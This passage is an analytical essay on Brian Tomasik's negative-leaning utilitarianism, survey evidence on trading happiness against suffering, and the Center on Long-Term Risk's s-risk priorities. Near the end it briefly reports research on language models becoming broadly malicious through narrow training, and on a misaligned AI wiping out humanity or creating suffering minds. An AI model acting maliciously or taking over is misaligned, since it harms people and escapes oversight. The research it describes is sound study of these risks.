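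*Utilitarian Exchange Rates* (2014), an essay on Reducing Suffering by an unnamed friend of Tomasik's, calls the exchange rate between happiness and suffering "ultimately arbitrary". The writer asks which rate seems most compelling. When judging how much extra healthy life would make up for a minute of burning alive, they find it hard to ignore the good they could do in those years. To remove such influences, they imagine machines that deliver only the raw feelings. The suffering may then seem just as bad, while the happiness seems much less good. The writer can't tell whether this change in intuition corrects a mistake or introduces one.

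If there is a fact about how much happiness equals a given amount of suffering, the negative-leaning view has to explain why suffering should count for more than an equal amount of happiness. Ord objects that its supporters would be substituting their own tastes for other people's, like someone who thinks feeding people mushrooms is bad for them because he dislikes mushrooms. Tomasik asks which of a person's own judgments we should use instead, since someone in extreme bliss might accept an eternity of suffering to prolong it. As in his consent-based view, he sides with the person in agony. This explains his position but gives someone who sides with the person in bliss no reason to change their mind.

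### Very large numbers

Scope neglect may explain why Tomasik refuses to accept hell in exchange for any number of days in heaven. The philosopher John Broome raises a broader doubt in a passage that Stafforini quoted in the thread. He argues that even the best philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people, so nobody should trust intuitions about such numbers. He compares ethics to bridge building. Early builders could judge a log by eye, but engineers have to calculate the thickness of a suspension bridge's cables, which are thinner than intuition would suggest. Broome thinks we depend on theory even more in ethics, because our mistakes there are not exposed by anything like a bridge collapse.

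This doubt affects Tomasik's three beliefs to different degrees. The belief that nausea can be worth accepting for extra days with a friend is fairly safe, because it involves familiar amounts. So is the belief that no pain is infinitely worse than another, since we can judge each step of the burning sequence by comparing one day with perhaps ten. Distrusting our intuitions about large numbers even supports this second belief, because much of the resistance to it comes from the feeling that no number of mild pains could be as bad as torture. The doubt applies most strongly to the belief about hell, which covers every number of happy days, however large.

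Still, scope neglect can't be the whole explanation. A forum member writing as Arepo offered Tomasik a thousand years of bliss in exchange for a picosecond in hell, keeping the number of years modest to avoid scope neglect. Tomasik thought a picosecond too short to count as an experience, but said he would refuse even a fraction of a second of hell for those thousand years. Hedonic Treader said he would work really hard to get that deal. *Utilitarian Exchange Rates* also asks why large quantities of suffering don't seem to shrink in our minds as much as large quantities of happiness do. Tomasik's second thoughts about headaches fit this pattern. He recoiled from an immense number of days with a headache, but giving up the same number of happy days seemed no great loss, whereas simply failing to grasp the number should have weakened both reactions.

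Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, defends the related intuition that two years of excruciating torture is worse than any number of minute-long hangnail pains, each felt by a different person. He grants for the sake of argument that nobody can properly imagine billions of years of hangnail pain, so he uses smaller amounts, comparing the torture with 4 years of hangnail pain, then 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. Many people stay just as confident that the torture is worse. Pummer argues that if some larger number would change their minds, their confidence should start to slip as the number grows. Since it doesn't, they have reason to think they would still judge the torture worse if they could imagine any number of hangnails.

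He also considers an opposing argument. Ten thousand hangnail pains might seem worse than one second of torture, 20,000 worse than two seconds, and so on at the same ratio. Pummer replies that many people lose confidence in the comparison once the torture lasts for minutes or hours, well before the numbers become unimaginable.

His own series is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the balance would tip at ten billion years of hangnail pain. At 128 years, a reader has covered only about a hundred-millionth of that distance, so any loss of confidence would be too small to notice. We should therefore expect steady confidence whether or not a tipping point exists. A similar defence of the belief about hell, using days in heaven instead of hangnails, would have the same weakness.

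### What surveys have found

Surveys can show whether Tomasik's reactions are unusual, but not that they are reliable, because respondents may share the limits of imagination that Stafforini described.

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked 474 Americans about a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always feel as if they are falling in love and the rest as if they are being tortured. For the world's existence to be better than its non-existence, participants said on average that about 76% of its people would have to be happy, or roughly three for each unhappy one. Participants who considered the share of happy time within each life gave almost the same answer, 75%.

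In another study, 356 people saw a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), where −1 was only slightly worse than neutral and +1 only slightly better. Each participant considered one combination of mild or extreme happiness with mild or extreme suffering. The last column below gives the exchange rate each average would imply if "mild" means 1 point and "extreme" means 100.

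| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share who must be happy | Units of happiness per unit of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 0.05 |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 160 |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 1.8 |

No single exchange rate is consistent with all four answers. Taken literally, the second row implies that suffering has far *less* weight than happiness, since fewer than five barely happy people would make up for one person in the worst suffering imaginable. Participants' answers did vary with intensity, but far too little for these averages to measure an exchange rate.

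A third study, with 278 participants, comes closest to testing Stafforini's explanation. Caviola and colleagues described the happiness and suffering as mild and exactly equal in intensity, and excluded the four people who rejected this assumption. Participants still required an average of 62% happiness for populations and 60% for lives. However, the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, compared with about 20% in the earlier mild-against-mild condition. The researchers conclude that people may perceive suffering as more intense and also give it somewhat more weight at equal intensity. On average, then, Stafforini and Tomasik each seem to be partly right, although the remaining weight on suffering, about 1.5 to 1, is tiny compared with Tomasik's.

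The results changed when Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million neutral people. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant "equally good", adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. The two scores' distances from 4 did not differ significantly.

The philosopher William MacAskill reports this symmetric result in *What We Owe the Future*. Magnus Vinding objects that MacAskill leaves out the studies in which people required more happiness than suffering. Vinding also cites a pilot in which the same researchers asked 172 people how many happy people a new world with 10 suffering people would need before they would push a button to create it. The typical answer was about 100 to 1, a figure that also appears in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on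 preventing worst-case outcomes*. MacAskill describes his result correctly, but Vinding is right that it doesn't represent the research as a whole. The wide spread of answers suggests that people have no settled view of how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering, so neither reading is a reliable account of what the public believes.

Part of the conflict may come from how the study questions were worded. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, notes that some of the results seem contradictory and that the researchers overlooked a possible explanation. David Reinstein describes this explanation in *Unjournal eval. of Caviola et al, 2022 "Population ethical intuitions"*, pointing out that the first three studies asked when a world is "overall positive" but never when it is "overall negative". A cautious person might require 75% happy people before calling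 a world positive and 75% unhappy people before calling it negative, while weighing happiness and suffering equally. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none.

The Future of Life Institute's survey is much larger but provides less evidence about trade-offs. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) reports the first 14,866 people's answers to an open online survey that accompanied his book *Life 3.0*. One question was what a future civilisation should strive for. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, "minimizing suffering" was the most popular aim, and roughly a third of respondents ranked it first. The respondents chose to take part, and someone can rank this aim first and still think that enough happiness would outweigh any suffering.

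In November 2015, Tomasik surveyed workers on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. *A Small Mechanical Turk Survey on Ethics and Animal Welfare*, published on Reducing Suffering, reports 99 usable responses. Tomasik asked respondents to imagine a genie who offers extra years of happy, youthful life to anyone who first agrees to burn in petrol flames for one minute. About 45% said they would refuse however many years they were offered. Tomasik lists several problems with the question. Some people may have distrusted the genie, expected permanent burns, or not wanted a longer life anyway, and the large numbers among the options may have influenced their answers.

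None of these surveys can reliably distinguish a very high exchange rate from lexical priority. In a world of 1,000 people, someone who wants a million happy people for each tortured one has to answer 100%, as does someone who thinks no number is enough. Averages don't show how many people gave that answer. Tomasik's survey has a separate option for absolute refusal, but the option just before it covers everything from 15 years to a trillion trillion trillion years. Fifteen years of life for one minute of burning is already a ratio of almost eight million to one, so that option groups together people with enormously different exchange rates.

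The finding closest to a lexical result among groups of people comes from a pilot by Rozin and Royzman (2001), which Caviola and colleagues describe. Participants could press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All refused, and all but one said that no number of beneficiaries would change their mind. But the pilot had only 14 participants, and some may have objected to causing the pain themselves, whatever they thought of the outcome. Others may have meant only that no number they could picture would be enough.

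## From the ethics to s-risk work: the practical claim and the record of the Center on Long-Term Risk

Tomasik's claim that all three views imply roughly the same actions rests mainly on comparing two numbers. The first is the ratio of happiness to suffering that a typical classical utilitarian would expect in humanity's future, which the version of the essay on Reducing Suffering puts at perhaps 1:1 to 10:1, and certainly no higher than 1000:1. The second is the weight he would give suffering if he adopted the negative-leaning view, which is more than 1,000,000 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, also in the classical utilitarian's units.

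A future is good overall if its ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds the weight placed on suffering. Tomasik's highest ratio is 1,000 and his weight is over 1,000,000, so the future falls short by a factor of at least 1,000. Strict negative utilitarians also judge this future worse than nothing, as do believers in a lexical threshold if some of the suffering lies above the threshold.

Strict and threshold negative utilitarians could still disagree about whether to prevent a little agony or a great deal of mild pain. Tomasik answers that a strict negative utilitarian may care vastly more about extreme suffering, and that the world doesn't contain astronomically less of it than of mild pain. If agony counted 1,000 times as much as mild pain and were 100 times rarer, it would still account for ten times as much of the total badness. But if it counted only 10 times as much, mild pain would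 account for more of the total, and the two views would lead to different work.

### How far the agreement extends

The result depends heavily on the weight given to suffering. With a weight of 5 and a 10:1 ratio of happiness to suffering, each unit of suffering cancels five units of happiness and leaves five, so the future is good. Someone with that weight is not negative-leaning in Tomasik's sense. His three views agree partly because he defined the mildest of them so strictly. At the average weight of about 1.5 among Caviola and colleagues' participants, even a 2:1 future would be good.

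The ratios are Tomasik's own estimates, which he gives without derivation, and other people's estimates are very different. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, mentions that some notable effective altruists privately estimated the ratio at 1,000,000:1. At that ratio, the future breaks even with a weight of 1,000,000 and is clearly good with a weight of 100,000. Althaus and Gloor consider the estimate far too high, because we know so little about the far future that such a lopsided prediction would need enormous evidence. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that estimate, but it doesn't show that the ratio is as low as 10:1.

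People who agree that the future will be bad overall could still disagree about which projects to fund. Suppose one project would prevent one unit of severe suffering, and another would add two million units of happiness without adding any suffering. A strict negative utilitarian and a threshold theorist would both fund the first. A negative-leaning utilitarian who gives suffering 1,000,000 times as much weight as happiness would fund the second, because the choice depends on how much each project changes, whatever the ratio of happiness to suffering in the future as a whole. To defend the practical claim, Tomasik would have to show that projects of the second kind are rare.

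Tomasik argued in the forum post that people might build enormous computers to simulate pleasure, but that the risk of someone using a small part of them to simulate hells would "never become tiny enough" for a negative-leaning utilitarian to favour building them. He made an exception only for computers that also reduced suffering elsewhere.

Hedonic Treader had already argued against this, and repeated the argument in the thread on 24 March 2013. On this account, a 10% chance of an invention that gives pleasure at 10% of agony's intensity is enough, if people use it thousands of times more often than anyone feels agony. With 5,000 uses for each instance of agony, and each use lasting as long as the agony, the expected pleasure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 5,000, or 50 times the agony. Hedonic Treader called this "easily plausible". Tomasik replied the next day that he had read the argument but not yet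 answered it, and that it had partly prompted his post.

The case succeeds against anyone whose weight is below 50. At Tomasik's weight of 1,000,000, people would have to use the invention more than 100 million times for each instance of agony, and on the strict and threshold views no number of uses would be enough. So Tomasik can keep his conclusion about computing power only with the very large weight. The forum post seemed to suggest that the probability of hells was enough to support the conclusion, but it isn't. A small risk of agony can be worth taking for a large expected gain unless agony counts for enormously more.

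### Astronomical suffering before the three views

Tomasik wrote the first version of *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* in December 2011, fifteen months before the forum post that set out the three views. The essay gives a probability of about 70% that space colonisation by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it reduced (Tomasik, 2011). He revised it several times up to 2019, so individual figures may be later than the first version.

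He describes several ways colonisation could multiply suffering. Settlers might take wild animals to other planets, where most would die soon after birth, as they do on Earth. Scientists or advanced AI systems might run simulations detailed enough to contain creatures that feel pain. An AI might also rely on vast numbers of learning programs that resemble the pain systems in our brains closely enough to suffer. Colonists could rescue suffering aliens, but Tomasik doubts that this would make up for the harm. Life on planets captures only a tiny fraction of the energy from stars, and a civilisation that captured more of it could run far more minds than it could rescue.

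He also considers the argument that humans should colonise space before a less compassionate species does. Suppose colonisation guided by human values causes 0.5 units of suffering, and colonisation by aliens or by a rogue AI causes 1. If there is a 50% chance that a rogue AI takes over colonisation from Earth, that colonisation causes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units on average. Staying on Earth is then better unless the chance that aliens would colonise instead is above 75%. Tomasik thinks it is hard to be that confident about aliens, but he admits that other plausible numbers would reverse the result.

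His 70% estimate counts only suffering. A classical utilitarian could accept it and still welcome colonisation for the happiness it would bring, so the case against colonisation also depends heavily on how one weighs suffering against happiness.

Yet Tomasik doesn't recommend trying to stop it. He argues that those who keep developing the technology will eventually hold most of the power, and that opponents have only a tiny chance of winning. He proposes a bargain in which people who care most about suffering let others spread into space in return for stronger safeguards. He compares the situation to an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. In tournaments of this game run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, the most successful strategies never betrayed first. Tomasik also fears that confrontation would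 give concern for suffering a bad name. He credits the case for cooperation to Carl Shulman, whose view he at first resisted.

This strategy gives people a reason not to act on the world-destruction argument, even if they accept it in theory. It also makes choosing among the three views less urgent, because the same safeguards would serve the aims of all three.

### An institute built on a family of views

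Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* says that Tomasik started a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to name a new organisation that would study future suffering. The Foundational Research Institute began that month, less than four months after the forum post. The present organisation also traces its history to a student group in Switzerland.

Gloor's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) is the Center on Long-Term Risk's main statement of its ethics. He argues from four intuitions, any of which could lead someone to put suffering first, and doesn't try to build a complete theory from them.

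One intuition is that creating happy beings is less urgent than helping those who already exist. Gloor imagines a choice between flying to an empty planet to create 1,000,000 happy beings and flying to another planet to rescue 1,000 beings from misery. Many people would rescue the 1,000 first.

Gloor's next example resembles Tomasik's refusal of a day in hell. Gloor offers a choice between dying painlessly now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual world. He accepts that some people would take the bliss, but questions whether they may make the same trade on behalf of others. You might walk barefoot over hot sand for the pleasure of a swim. Now suppose you control a computer that can create experiences, and you could devote 10% of it to painful moments on hot sand and 90% to happy moments in the sea, with no memory or anticipation connecting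 them. It is much less obvious that running this program would be good. The example suggests that Tomasik's willingness to endure nausea for time with a friend may show little about whether happiness outweighs pain impersonally.

Gloor's third intuition is that happiness consists in the absence of suffering. He pictures 1,000 monks meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes, and asks whether it matters much if someone releases a harmless gas that makes them euphoric. His fourth intuition is that other values have diminishing returns. Many people want a happy civilisation to exist but don't think one a billion times larger would be close to a billion times better. They do think each additional miserable life is just as bad as the last.

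These intuitions don't form a single view. The fourth conflicts with Tomasik's assumption of linearity, which allows a way out of his contradiction that he had rejected. Gloor recommends staying uncertain among plausible theories and allowing for values besides suffering. This gave the institute a broader base than the essay's three views did, although a reader who rejects all four intuitions has no reason to join.

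### Better futures before more certain ones

Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying tickets in a lottery over possible futures. A few tickets lead to utopia, many to a mixture of happiness and serious suffering, and some to suffering on an unprecedented scale. Buying more tickets is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds one's exchange rate, which is also Tomasik's test. They advise people with suffering-focused values to work on removing the worst tickets instead. Few people were working on avoiding very bad outcomes, and doing so may also be easier than achieving an almost perfect one.

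One of their examples of an s-risk is an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones. The views Tomasik describes differ on whether this future is good overall. If each being's happiness or misery is equally strong, the future contains ten billion times as much happiness as misery, so it is good overall even if misery counts 1,000,000 times as much. A strict negative utilitarian would disagree. People who hold any of these views would still want to prevent the event, so they can agree on reducing s-risks more easily than on the value of the future.

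Gloor (2018) extended this reasoning to specific causes in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, which calls a view "downside-focused" if, given the facts, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. The term covers some views about equality and rights as well as negative utilitarianism. Among views that weigh happiness against suffering, he estimates that a weight of 100, or perhaps 1,000, on extreme suffering is enough to qualify, and that priorities become less clear at lower weights. By his estimate, the practical agreement holds for weights far below Tomasik's million, though not for all weights.

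To explain why s-risks take priority, he supposes that in 10% of possible futures life on Earth continues as it is now, and in another 10% astronomical suffering spreads through space. Turning every future of the first kind into paradise would remove less suffering than making the second kind one percentage point less likely.

Preventing extinction has mixed effects from this standpoint. Gloor thought that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would probably leave survivors who rebuilt, and he estimated a roughly 80–93% chance that such a catastrophe would only delay space colonisation. Preventing the catastrophe would make colonisation somewhat more likely, but might also produce a more stable world with better values. He tentatively judged that the added risk outweighed the benefit, but stressed how uncertain this was.

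AI is different because a misaligned system that wiped out humanity could still colonise space. It might create suffering minds because they were useful for its goals. Making AI share human values could therefore prevent both extinction and vast suffering. Gloor worried most about a near miss, in which an AI that almost shared our values might create many more conscious minds than one with random goals, but in terrible conditions. So he favoured work that guards against the worst failures, such as designing AI systems that people can correct.

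He also held that downside-focused altruists should not increase the risk of extinction, and that efforts to prevent extinction can be part of a fair compromise with people who value humanity's survival. The institute's cooperative stance thus follows the strategy Tomasik had adopted in his essay on astronomical suffering, rather than the arithmetic in his essay on the three views, which would by itself favour a future without people.

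### Tracing Tomasik's influence

The institute's two foundational texts from 2016 don't name *Three types of negative utilitarianism*. Althaus and Gloor instead cite *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* and say that Tomasik "essentially coined the term" for suffering risks there. Gloor's case for suffering-focused ethics lists threshold and consent-based negative utilitarianism among the views on which nothing can compensate for torture-level suffering. A footnote refers to an unnamed post by Tomasik on why some people tend to judge lives and outcomes as bad overall. In 2018 Gloor thanked Tomasik for his help and cited his discussion of utopia.

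Direct citations of the essay are scarce, and Tomasik's clearest influence came through his other writing and his part in founding the institute. The essay may also have had a less visible influence, since its claim that people with different theories can share priorities resembles Gloor's approach, and he and Tomasik worked in the same small circle. But Gloor reaches that conclusion through moral uncertainty and a wider range of intuitions, without Tomasik's ratios, and would have had reasons to do so without the essay.

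Tomasik's formal role became advisory. According to the EA Forum, he advises the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk listed him as an advisor in 2026.

### The Center's priorities since 2020

The institute took its present name in March 2020, after moving to London. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that it left "suffering" out of the name because academics tended to associate the word with charity or activism on present-day problems, but kept it in its tagline and mission statement. Its first priority for 2021 was cooperation and conflict between advanced AI systems, and its second was malevolence.

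In its appeal to donors for 2023, the Center gave several reasons to support work on s-risks. One was the combination of suffering-focused ethics with concern for the long-term future. Two others, which a classical utilitarian could accept, were that the future might not be good enough to justify putting survival ahead of quality, and that few others in AI safety worked on the problem. The Center also argued that its research on conflict between AI systems would be useful to people with no particular interest in s-risks. People can therefore support the work without accepting negative utilitarianism, though we can't tell from these arguments what first motivated the people doing it.

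The Center told donors that it left much of its research unpublished because drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful. It acknowledged that this made an informative public review of its progress difficult, so outsiders have to judge its priorities from its published plans and papers.

By 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk's research had become largely technical. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes two main agendas. One agenda, on model personas, examines how language models acquire broad dispositions, such as malice, during training. Center researchers collaborated on the first paper on "emergent misalignment", the finding that a model trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour can become malicious in general. They also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training examples so that the model is less likely to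 show it when nobody asks. This research bears on s-risks because a malicious AI might cause suffering deliberately, whereas an indifferent one would cause it only as a side effect. In unpublished work, the researchers have tested whether training on games in which one player's gain is the other's loss makes models spiteful.

The other agenda concerns safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how parties bargain that leave each party at least as well off as before, no matter how the original bargaining would have gone. For instance, two AI systems might agree that any threats between them will target something harmless. If negotiations then broke down and one side carried out its threat, nobody would suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk is drafting policies to encourage AI systems to bargain this way and plans to propose them to AI companies.

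In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk listed Gloor's case for suffering-focused ethics under "Fundamentals" in its website menu. In 2026 the menu lists the two research agendas and no longer has that heading. A menu is weak evidence about what the staff believe, but the change fits the way the Center now presents itself, as a group working on AI safety.

Other people concerned with the long-term future have moved closer to the Center on Long-Term Risk's priorities. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, sees a significant shift over the past few years towards AI risks other than extinction. Possible causes include faster AI progress, greater optimism about alignment and worries about government in the United States. A person's focus on the quality of the future is therefore weaker evidence of their ethics than it was in 2016.

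The Center for Reducing Suffering argues openly from its moral values about how societies should govern AI. Alongside its replies to Ord and Gustafsson, it has published *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*, which warns that AI could increase suffering by enabling misuse, intensifying conflict, strengthening harmful institutions or concentrating power. The Center on Long-Term Risk also worries about conflict involving AI, but it looks for ways to change how the systems themselves behave and bargain.
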